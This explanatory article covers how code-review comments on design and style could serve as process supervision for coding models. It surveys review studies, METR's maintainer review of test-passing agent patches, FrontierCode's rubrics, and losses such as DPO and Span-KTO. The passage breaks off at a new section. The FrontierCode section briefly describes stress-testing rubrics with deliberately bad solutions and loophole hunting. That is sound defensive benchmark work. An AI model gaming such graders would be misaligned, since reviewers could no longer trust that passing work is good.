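# Design and style review comments as process supervision for coding models

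## What is a design or style review comment, and what is process supervision?

In code review, a common practice in software teams, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it is added. The reviewer usually leaves short comments next to particular lines, pointing out, for example, that a name is misleading, a check is missing, or a block repeats existing code. Many of these comments are about code that already works.

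Language models now write a good deal of code, and a common way to train them is to reward code that passes automated tests. Review comments are another possible source of feedback, and they cover matters such as architecture, naming and error handling that tests mostly don't check. Training on these comments might teach a model to write better first drafts, before it has seen any comment, or it might only make the model better at satisfying reviewers once they have complained. The comments also matter to AI safety researchers, because some of them argue that feedback on how a system works is safer than feedback on the results it gets, and a comment on design seems at first to be the former kind.

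### One pull request, from diff to merge

A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that other people review before anyone merges it. Its core is the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, describe a pull request to Apache Flink, a data-processing system, with this in its diff, slightly simplified here (a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign an added one):

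```diff
- Time DEFAULT_PERIODIC_COMPACTION_TIME = (thirty days);
+ Duration DEFAULT_PERIODIC_COMPACTION_TIME = (thirty days);
```

The author was replacing one way of representing a length of time with another. Thirty days remain thirty days.

On most large projects, a server then builds the changed program and runs automated tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The same server often checks formatting and other mechanical rules. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a change by GitHub's Copilot agent that did what the developer had asked for but failed because it broke the project's formatting rules. The developer corrected the formatting, tidied the agent's tests and merged the change.

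After the automated tests run, a person reviews the change. The Flink reviewer asked the author to rename the constant to `DEFAULT_PERIODIC_COMPACTION_DURATION` so that the name would match the new type. An author who agrees with such a comment changes the name wherever it occurs and submits a revised diff. The tests run again, with the same results as before, and the reviewer looks at the revised diff. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, describe a cycle of patch, comments and revision that can repeat several times before the change is accepted or the author abandons it. A maintainer decides what goes into the project.

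### Two warnings that print the same text

Design and style comments can be about more than taste. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more at stake than a mismatched name. FrontierCode is a benchmark of coding tasks from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, and open-source maintainers wrote its acceptance criteria.

One of the tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The model has to put all of them behind one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and writes to standard error, the output channel that programs keep for diagnostics, whether or not the user has asked for verbose output. Some warnings run over several lines, and for these the criteria require a single chained statement, here with placeholders for the wording of the message:

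```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n"
              << "third line\n";
```

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 consistently took this form instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
std::cerr << "third line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for the standard-error stream. Since `LOG_WARNING()` prints its prefix and then returns that same stream, both versions send the same characters to the same place in the same order. It is easy to see how a programmer could arrive at the mixed version. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` three times would print the prefix three times, and switching to `std::cerr` after the first line avoids that. (So does chaining.)

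The mixed version is correct only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream. Only `LOG_WARNING()` should rely on that fact, but now the call site, where the program issues the warning, depends on it too. If a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the chained version would send the whole message to the file, but the mixed version would send only the first line and leave the other two on the user's screen, without the sentence that explained them. The maintainer would have to find every such place by hand, which the new function was supposed to make unnecessary. The FrontierCode criteria therefore classify this as a blocker, a fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code.

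No test that compares the program's printed text with the expected text can catch this fault, because the two versions print the same text on every input. A script could catch it by searching the source for stray uses of `std::cerr`, or a test could substitute another `LOG_WARNING()` and record where the lines go. But somebody has to think of the fault before writing either check, and both checks examine how the code fits together rather than what it prints.

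### Comments that preserve behaviour and comments on untested behaviour

A design or style comment is a review comment that the author can follow or ignore without changing the result of any existing test. This definition covers two different kinds of comment, each worth naming.

A *behaviour-preserving comment* asks for a change after which the program does exactly what it did before. Comments on naming, duplicated code and the boundaries between modules are mostly like this, and so are the Flink and `LOG_WARNING()` comments. Crupi and colleagues took another from Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software. Slightly simplified, the code under review was:

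```java
if (userIdEnv != null && !userIdEnv.isBlank()) {
    auth = StringUtils.defaultString(userIdEnv);
```

`StringUtils.defaultString` turns a missing value into an empty string. The pull request had just added a condition on the line above that already rules out a missing value, so the call does nothing, and the reviewer asked the author to remove it.

An *untested-behaviour comment* asks for a change that does alter what the program does, in a situation that no existing test covers. An exception that the code silently swallows is the classic case. A missing clean-up is another. This invented Python function has both:

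```python
def load_settings(path):
    try:
        return json.load(open(path))
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

Say the project has two tests. One loads a valid settings file and expects its contents; the other asks for a file that does not exist and expects empty settings. The function passes both. A reviewer might still object that `except Exception` hides every possible error, so that a user with one misplaced comma in the file gets empty settings and no explanation. The reviewer might add that the function never explicitly closes the file. The revision would be:

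```python
def load_settings(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return {}
```

Both tests pass as before. Given a malformed file, though, the old function carried on and the new one stops with an error.

The difference matters because a test can replace a comment about untested behaviour. Once somebody adds a test with a malformed file, that test catches the problem the reviewer described, and the comment no longer meets the definition. No test of output can replace the `LOG_WARNING()` comment.

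Under this definition, untested-behaviour comments also overlap with ordinary bug reports. Crupi and colleagues found a pull request that shortens two long strings to 16,000 characters each and, by mistake, assigns the shortened version of the second string to the first variable. The human reviewers missed it, and the project merged the change. Most programmers would call this a bug, not a design problem. But unless a test supplies an over-long second string, a comment pointing out the mistake changes no test result. The line between the two therefore depends on what the test suite covers, which is a little arbitrary but probably unavoidable for any definition based on tests.

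### What human reviewers comment on

Researchers have long counted review comments by type. The counts below sort comments by whether the problem affects what the software does, but none recorded whether a fix would change a test result. Their figures are therefore a fair guide to the share of behaviour-preserving comments, but they don't separate untested-behaviour comments from other "functional" ones.

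Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software, mostly by sitting in on the meetings and recording them, and 23 reviews of student code. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality, which gave 388 defects in the company reviews and 371 in the student reviews. Functional defects might make the system fail when it runs. Evolvability defects made the code harder to understand or change, more prone to error, or inconsistent with a standard. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company defects and 85% of the student defects were evolvability defects.

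Mäntylä and Lassenius divided evolvability defects into visual representation (indentation, blank lines), documentation (names as well as code comments) and structure. Visual representation accounted for only about a tenth in either setting. In the company, structure accounted for 55%, ranging from code in the wrong module to cases where the reviewer thought the author should have solved the problem in a different way. They suggest that spotting the latter takes experience and good knowledge of the development environment. Their functional group includes "resource" defects, such as a failure to release memory, and "check" defects, such as ignoring a function's return value. Comments on such defects are untested-behaviour comments if the tests had missed them, and the programmers had done at least some testing before the review.

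The researchers classed doubtful cases as functional, which tends to lower the share of non-functional defects they report. One person did nearly all the labelling, although the second author relabelled 95 defects and agreed on 82% of them. The 85% may be too high, because the students' grades depended partly on how many defects they reported, and easily spotted defects such as a poor variable name take little effort to report.

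Reviewers can also make comments that nobody acts on, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, classified the changes that authors made to their code during review. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did: ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular-dynamics package written mostly in C. Evolvability changes made up 81% of 892 changes in a random sample of ConQAT tasks, 75% of 361 in its most recent tasks, and 69% of 216 in GROMACS. Changes to code comments were the largest single category, and changes to identifiers also ranked high. Between 10% and 22% of the changes had no review comment behind them, and the ConQAT developers said that in their project these were almost always the author's own idea.

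These figures are shares of changes, so they don't measure how often review leads to a change. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks went through review with no changes.

Design and style comments can matter even when the program runs the same either way. The best evidence Mäntylä and Lassenius cite is an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same job but differed in structure. Adding a feature took 28% longer in the worse one, and fixing errors took 36% longer. As in the `LOG_WARNING()` case, the extra work falls on whoever changes the code next.

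The newer counts mostly agree with the older ones. Crupi and colleagues read 739 human comments from 40 popular Java and Python projects and kept the 447 that asked for an improvement. Of these, 266 (60%) asked for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. The total share of requests that preserve behaviour is at least 60%, because requests to fix documentation are counted separately.

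Cynthia and colleagues labelled 340 comments by human reviewers on pull requests that AI agents had written and projects had accepted. They separated comments by core developers, the most active contributors to a project, from those by peripheral developers. Evolvability issues made up 52.8% of core developers' comments and 59.3% of peripheral developers' comments, while functional issues made up 24.9% and 18.3%. Much of the rest was questions and general discussion, a category the older studies did not have. Without it, the split between evolvability and function is about 68:32 for core developers and 76:24 for peripheral ones, so human reviewers seem to raise much the same kinds of issues with agents as with each other.

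Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, found a different distribution when they had a language model label 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests. Refactoring, documentation and style together made up about 36%, while the largest single theme was core implementation and features, at 38.5%. The labels probably explain part of the gap. The keywords for the implementation theme include "pattern", "approach" and "helper", so a suggestion to solve the problem differently, which Mäntylä and Lassenius would have put under structure, could easily be labelled as implementation. The model's labels also differed from a human annotator's on about a fifth of the comments in a test sample.

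The other likely reason is that Haider and Zimmermann describe no step that removes comments by review bots, which comment on different things than people do. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that 75.9% of the comments by CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, concern function and 24.1% evolvability, nearly the reverse of the human ratio. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) compares four automated tools with human reviewers and likewise finds that the tools raise design, documentation and maintainability much less often. A collection that mixes human and bot comments will therefore understate how often people raise these issues, and a model trained on it will learn from that skewed mix.

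Many review comments don't raise a concern about the code. In a random sample of 100 comments from Java projects, Gunawardena and colleagues found only 29 that did. They then classified 417 concerns and judged that software could have accurately detected 38% of them without a human. In their example, a text search can find a function with no description, but only someone who understands the function can tell that its description leaves out the important part.

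### Training, reward, and the two kinds of supervision

A language model is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to calculate how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training the model means changing its weights. Two training methods matter for code review.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with good answers and adjust the weights so that the good answers become more probable. For a coding model the prompt might be a task description and the answer a diff that a maintainer merged. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the successive pieces of the answer, training lowers the sum

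−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each piece of the good answer a high probability. The model learns by imitation, and no one scores its own attempts.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes the attempts itself, and each attempt is called a rollout. A test suite, a person or another model gives each rollout a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable. For code, a simple reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. Many versions of the method compare each rollout's reward with the average for the same task. Suppose a model attempts the `LOG_WARNING()` task four times and writes the chained version twice and the mixed version twice. All four pass the tests, so each gets a reward of 1 and the average is also 1. No rollout is better than average, so training on these attempts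 doesn't push the model towards either version.

That reward is an example of *outcome supervision*, which is training feedback based on the final result, such as whether the tests pass. *Process supervision* is training feedback based on whether the steps were good, judged apart from the final result. The usual example comes from mathematics, where researchers have compared the two most directly. If a pupil makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer, a teacher who marks only the answer gives full marks, while one who marks each line of working takes some off.

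For a coding agent, the counterpart of the working is the trajectory, the full record of the files it read, the commands it ran, the edits it made and the final diff for a task. A reviewer on a typical project sees only the final diff. The reviewer who rejects the mixed version of the warning therefore hasn't seen the agent's working, and has no complaint about the output either.

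## How often does code that passes its tests still draw design and style objections?

The most direct measurement comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In March 2026, it asked open-source maintainers to review patches that had already passed their tests. AI agents had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. The benchmark's grader runs a set of tests on each patch and counts the issue as resolved if the patch passes.

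METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's per-model counts add up to 265 patches that had passed the grader. The rest seem to belong to a separate check of whether the grader was failing good patches, which it had done on one of 27 issues. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches were human but not which ones, though METR concedes they could sometimes have guessed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their reason, and estimated how far it had come towards being mergeable.

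On average, the share of attempts that the maintainers would have merged was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

The two gaps are enough to recover the underlying rates. If *a* is the average share of attempts that passed the tests and *m* the share that maintainers would have merged, then

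*a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *m* ≈ 23% and *a* ≈ 58%. So the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the agent patches that passed, against nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

METR warns against treating this as a fair comparison between models and people, or as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a comment, whereas people usually revise their code after review. Better prompting might remove many of the complaints about quality. The study also covers only models up to late 2025, one benchmark, and one harness (the program through which a model reads files and runs commands). The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, which leaves less room for bad design than a large change does.

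### Why maintainers rejected the patches

Part of the gap comes from functional errors rather than design. The maintainers sorted their rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of the core functionality, meaning the patch had a bug or didn't resolve the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

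The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

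The 24 points overstate how often design alone stopped a merge, because they include rejections for bugs that better tests could have caught. Only the rejections for code quality are likely to involve many problems that no test of output could catch. Even some of those complaints may have been mechanical, because the maintainers had no linter (a program that checks code against style rules) to catch such problems first.

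On the other hand, the study probably understates how often the maintainers criticized the design. METR counted each rejection only under its main reason, so a patch with a bug and a clumsy structure may be counted only as a bug. A maintainer can also accept a patch and still ask for a better name. And METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it deleted leftover debugging files itself, so they had less to criticize.

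Maintainers' estimates of progress show that most of these rejections were for more than minor problems. The share of attempts they rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable was 23.8 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. So about 41% of the passing agent patches fell short of 80%, compared with around 15% of the human patches. Patches that still needed a fair amount of work therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the unadjusted gap, and near misses account for the other third.

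### What one reviewer's verdict is worth as a label

The 68% figure matters for training as well as for scoring. A maintainer of the same project had once accepted each of those 47 human patches, yet METR's maintainers rejected about 15 of them. Some of these rejections may reflect changes in project standards over time, or the fact that METR's maintainers had no test results and no author to question, rather than disagreement between people. METR's maintainers also considered most of the human patches close to acceptable, and at least half of the rejected ones must have been above the 80% mark.

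Suppose a developer wants to train a model on accept-or-reject labels, each from one maintainer, for 100 agent patches that pass their tests. If METR's adjustment is exactly right, 58 of the patches are fit to merge. Maintainers accept 40 of these and reject the other 18, along with the 42 that are unfit. So 18 of the 60 "reject" labels, or 30%, are wrong.

That calculation assumes that maintainers never accept an unfit patch. METR couldn't check this with its human patches, because the projects had merged every one of them. If maintainers accept a fraction *f* of unfit patches, the share of passing agent patches that are really fit to merge is

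(0.395 − *f*) / (0.68 − *f*),

where 0.395 is the acceptance rate for passing agent patches before rounding. With *f* = 0 this gives the 58% above. With *f* = 0.1 it gives 51%, and with *f* = 0.2 only 41%. METR's adjustment could then be too generous to the agents, and some of the "accept" labels would be wrong as well.

Random errors like these weaken a training signal without reversing it. If an accepted patch gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, a fit patch averages 0.68 and an unfit one averages *f*. Training still favours the fit patch as long as *f* is below 0.68, but it needs more examples. Adding reviewers also helps. If each maintainer independently accepts a fit patch 68% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 76% of the time and a majority of five 81%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since reviewers are likely to have doubts about the same borderline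 patches.

More examples don't help if the disagreement comes from stable taste. A model trained on labels from a maintainer who always dislikes small helper functions will learn to avoid small helper functions. METR's data can't separate taste from random error, because the two scikit-learn maintainers divided their patches between them and the other projects had one maintainer each. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest's gap may be larger because agents are worse at its code or because its maintainer is strict.

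The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Using the ends of that interval in the adjustment gives a gap of 16 to 30 points, so the 24-point figure is also rough.

### FrontierCode: criteria written before the code

Maintainers can reduce this noise by writing down their standards before anyone sees a solution. Cognition had them do this for FrontierCode, the benchmark with the `LOG_WARNING()` task. Lu and colleagues report that the first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Much of that work went into the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading a diff.

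Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker, such as readability or type safety. A solution that meets every blocker scores the total weight of the criteria it satisfies. A solution that misses one blocker scores zero, however good the rest of it is. The grader uses different methods for different criteria:

| What it checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests. On open-ended tasks a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that a different function name, say, doesn't cause a failure. |
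| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs shell commands, which must finish without an error. |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail. |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines may change. A language model sometimes checks where in a file the changes fall. |
| Code quality | Gives the diff and a written criterion to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. The judge's score must reach a threshold. |

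Cognition also tests the rubrics. The task writer tries to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a good but unusual solution to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it. Cognition's own agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The task writer also writes four solutions, ranging from poor to excellent, to check that their scores differ as they should. Other contributors and a Cognition researcher then review the task. These steps make a rubric more likely to apply its writer's standards consistently, but a different maintainer of the same project might still have chosen other blockers.

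In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. A patch scores zero if it doesn't work, if it touches forbidden files, or if it works but mixes `LOG_WARNING()` with `std::cerr`, so the remaining 87% doesn't measure how often maintainers would object to a patch's design.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Since the sets are nested, these averages imply a score of about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These estimates are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between the sets. On the easier tasks, Opus 4.8 already met most of the maintainers' requirements, including those for design.

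Newer models do better. CodingFleet, a website that tracks coding benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5 at 29.3% on Diamond, more than twice the score of Opus 4.8. The newest scores are in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, which also gives scores for the same models on the earlier version 1.1:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
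| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Scores fall on version 2.0 because the tasks are harder. They have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 67% more files on average. Many of the new criteria concern "thoroughness", such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code that the prompt didn't mention. Thoroughness concerns function, so the lower scores aren't evidence that newer models design code badly. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer flagship models since October, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

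Version 2.0 offers a second reason to doubt that merged code is a reliable standard. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's merged code, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. Some of METR's maintainers may therefore have been right to reject patches that their projects had once accepted.

All of these scores depend on Cognition, which sells a coding agent and has a commercial interest in which benchmarks customers trust. In June, Cognition said it had no plans to publish the tasks because it wanted to keep them out of training data. Withholding them also makes it hard for outsiders to examine the rubrics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so the page isn't an independent check.

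### What reviewers write on agents' pull requests

People comment on agents' code much less in everyday work than in METR's study, which paid maintainers to judge every patch. Cynthia and colleagues collected 6,819 pull requests that agents had written and projects had accepted by August 2025. Only 1,501 (22%) had review comments, with 9,403 comments in total. After the researchers removed comments by bots and by people outside their study, comments in other languages, and remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), 2,735 were left.

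In the sample of 340, more than half of the comments concerned evolvability, and about a fifth to a quarter concerned function. Questions and design discussion made up another 14.7% of core developers' comments and 13.5% of peripheral developers' comments. Core developers often proposed a different solution (18.2% of their comments), while peripheral developers often wanted the code reorganised (17.6%).

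A proposal for a different solution counts as an evolvability comment, but it can change what a program does. In one example, a reviewer asks the agent to call `GetIncludedPlatforms` instead of `GetAllPlatforms` throughout a file. Judging by their names, the two functions could easily return different lists. The share of comments that ask for behaviour-preserving changes is therefore probably somewhat lower than the share of evolvability comments.

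Not all of this code passed its tests, either. Automated checks succeeded on 51.2% of the agents' pull requests that core developers merged and 43.1% of those that peripheral developers merged, and no checks ran on some of them. The sample also excludes rejected pull requests, where reviewers may have had the most to object to.

People may have disliked some of the code in the other 78% without commenting on it. In 93% of the accepted pull requests, the person who gave the agent the task also merged the code, so nobody else may have read it. Developers can also fix code themselves instead of commenting. Core developers added their own commits to 28.3% of the pull requests they accepted, and peripheral developers to 23.5%. (The paper elsewhere counts 4,339 modified pull requests, which doesn't fit these percentages.) In a sample of those commits, refactoring and documentation made up 38.5%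 of the core developers' changes. A training set of review comments would miss all of these corrections, and if it treated pull requests without comments as approved, it would label as good some code that developers then fixed.

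## How can a written design comment become a training signal?

Training needs either text to imitate or a score to increase. A review comment such as "This handler swallows the exception; let it propagate" describes a fault and suggests a remedy, but it contains no corrected code and no score. Developers can convert it into a training signal in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the training changes the model's first draft or only its response to the comment.

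Suppose the task is to add a Python function that saves a report, and the model's first draft (invented here) is this:

```python
def save_report(report, path):
    try:
        write_file(path, report.render())
    except OSError:
        pass
```

The project's one test saves a report to a temporary folder and reads it back, and the draft passes. If the disk is full, though, the function returns as if nothing had happened and the report is lost. The reviewer leaves the comment, and the author submits this:

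```python
def save_report(report, path):
    write_file(path, report.render())
```

The test passes again. The exchange leaves a record of the task *x*, the first draft *y*₀, the comment *c* and the revised code *y*₁.

### Imitating the revised code

The most direct use of the record is supervised fine-tuning with *x*, *y*₀ and *c* as the input and *y*₁ as the answer. Training lowers

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*, *y*₀, *c*),

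which is the sum over successive pieces of text from the first section, written compactly. The result is a reviser, a model that turns a complaint into an edit. Because the faulty draft is part of the input, this loss never penalises the model for producing it. A model could become very good at removing such handlers on request and go on writing just as many of them.

A model can be trained to treat a review comment as an instruction and change the code to carry it out. Microsoft's CodeReviewer (2022) learned this task, among others, from open-source pull requests. Google's DIDACT (2023) learned it from the company's records of how its engineers work, including how they resolved review comments and repaired broken builds.

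To train the first draft, developers can remove the draft and the comment from the input and keep the same answer:

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*).

The model now learns to produce the reviewed version directly from the task. The comment influenced that version, but the model never sees the comment, and nothing in the example indicates that the missing `try` block is the important difference. The model can learn that only from many examples of reviewed code that lets errors propagate. It has probably seen plenty already, since much of the merged code in public repositories has been reviewed.

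A review record is more useful when the model itself wrote *y*₀, because the revised code then corrects one of the model's own habits. Chen and colleagues used this idea in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023). People wrote feedback on programs that a model had got wrong, a second model used the feedback to revise them, and the researchers kept the revisions that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned the original model on the tasks and the kept revisions, without the feedback. The method would transfer to design comments, but it would need a different filter. Both versions of `save_report` pass the test, so a person or an LLM judge would have to check whether a revision followed the comment.

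Self-distillation, a more recent approach, trains the first draft without discarding the comment. It uses one model in two roles. The teacher is the model with the task, the draft and the comment in its input, and the student is the same model with only the task. Training goes through the draft piece by piece and moves the student's probabilities for the next piece towards the teacher's. A typical loss is

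Σ KL( student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Say that after the line `def save_report(report, path):` the student gives 60% to opening a `try` block and 40% to calling `write_file` directly, while the teacher, with the comment in its input, gives 5% and 95%. The divergence at that point is about 1.1. Where the comment makes no difference to the next piece, it is close to zero. The correction therefore falls mostly on the words that the reviewer disliked, although nobody has marked them.

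Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train models this way on feedback such as error messages from running code. A design comment could replace the error message, but the teacher's quality depends on how well the model understands the comment. If the model thinks "let it propagate" means catching and logging the exception, training will teach it to do that in its first drafts.

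### Preferring the revision to the draft

Imitation raises the probability of the revised code without directly lowering that of the draft. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does use both. Its input is the task *x*, and its training example is a pair in which *y*₁ is the preferred answer and *y*₀ the rejected one. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, and define for any answer *y*

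*r*(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*_ref(*y* | *x*),

which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( β [ *r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₀) ] ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. Before training, both values of *r* are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the revision by 2 and lowers that of the draft by 3, the gap is 5. With β = 0.1 the loss is then about 0.47.

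Pairs from code review suit this loss because the two versions usually share most of their text. Both versions of `save_report` begin with the same `def` line, which is equally probable in each, so its contributions to *r*(*y*₁) and *r*(*y*₀) cancel. The first contributions that don't cancel come where the draft opens `try` and the revision calls `write_file`. Later shared lines don't cancel exactly, since they follow different text, but the training still depends much more on the edit than imitation does.

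The loss depends only on the gap between the revision's log-probability and the draft's, so it can fall even when both drop, for example if the revision's drops by 1 and the draft's by 6. The model then becomes less likely to write either version, and the loss doesn't control what it writes instead.

The before-and-after pairs are also noisy. An author revising a diff may respond to three comments, fix an unrelated bug and update the branch at the same time. Beller and colleagues found that some changes made during review don't respond to any comment. Training on a before-and-after pair treats all of these changes as the reviewer's preference. Developers could get cleaner pairs by having a model apply one comment at a time, but the pairs would then depend on how that model interprets the comment. The loss also doesn't use the text of the comment, which gives the reason for the edit.

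*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for code. One framework it describes, used to train the code-completion model aiXcoder-7B-v2, applies DPO to synthetic pairs built from reference code, which teaches the model to prefer code like the reference. A review pair is more specific, because the rejected version is one that a reviewer saw and objected to.

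### Span-KTO: learning from an engineer's next message

DPO requires two answers to the same task, but many complaints never lead to a second answer. The developer may give up or fix the code by hand. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) can be used in these cases because it requires only a verdict on a single answer. It is named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) adapts KTO to conversations with a coding agent and calls the result Span-KTO.

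The data came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Every message an engineer sends after the first is also, in effect, a review of what the assistant just did. The engineer may reject the work explicitly ("No, revert it") or implicitly, by restating the same requirement in different words. The team used Qwen-Plus, one of its own models, to label each round (one message from the engineer and the assistant's complete response) positive, neutral or negative. The model had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It separately recorded whether the engineer's verdict was fair, since an engineer can reject work that followed the instructions exactly.

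This produced 535,737 labels from 125,528 conversations. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praise an assistant, and when the work is good they mostly move on to the next request.

A span is a stretch of text with a single label, and in this data it is the assistant's whole response to one request. For a span *S*, *r*(*S*) is the same log-ratio as in DPO, added up over the span. The method keeps a running average *z* of *r* across recent spans and computes *a* = *r*(*S*) − *z*. The loss is

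−λ₊ σ(β*a*) for a positive span, and −λ₋ σ(−β*a*) for a negative one,

where λ₊ and λ₋ set the weight of each kind. Lowering the loss makes positive spans more probable and negative spans less probable than they were in the reference model. The push is strongest near *a* = 0 and fades as the span moves away from the average: at β*a* = −4 it is only about 7% of its maximum. Training therefore doesn't go on suppressing a response that has already become unlikely. Neutral spans get the ordinary imitation loss.

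In the running example, the engineer asks for a function to save reports, the assistant writes the version with the swallowed exception, and the engineer replies with the comment. The judge labels the assistant's response negative. Training then makes that response less probable given the original request, which affects how the model writes first drafts. After the comment, the assistant removes the handler, and the engineer asks for something else. If the judge labels this second response positive, training makes it more probable given a history that includes the comment, which teaches the model to revise. One conversation can train both skills, but positive labels are scarce, so most of the explicit feedback concerns what to avoid.

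The label is coarse, however. The rejected response also contains every file the assistant sensibly opened and every good line it wrote, and all of it gets the same negative label. An experiment with a simpler method suggests how much useful material negative spans contain. The team fine-tuned by imitation and changed only the weight on negative spans, measuring the average score on three versions of SWE-bench:

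| Weight on negative spans | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (negative spans dropped) | 37.2% |

Dropping the rejected responses lowered the score by more than four points, and only a slight reduction in weight helped. Halving the weight did more harm than dropping the spans entirely, which is odd and may be noise.

Span-KTO did better than ordinary and reweighted fine-tuning on all five benchmarks the team used. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of its harness, it scored 67.4% and reweighting scored 67.0%, so the simpler method achieved nearly all of the gain there. The comparison uses the best checkpoint (saved version) from each training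 run.

These gains show that engineers' replies contain a usable training signal. They are weak evidence about design comments, because most of the complaints were about other things. Execution errors made up 56.6% of the negative labels and misunderstood requests 21.1%. Complaints purely about design fall within the remaining 22%, unless the judge classed some of them as execution errors. The team also scored its agents' behaviour on execution errors, misunderstanding, omission, doing too much, inefficiency and communication, but not on code design.

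### Turning the comment into a criterion

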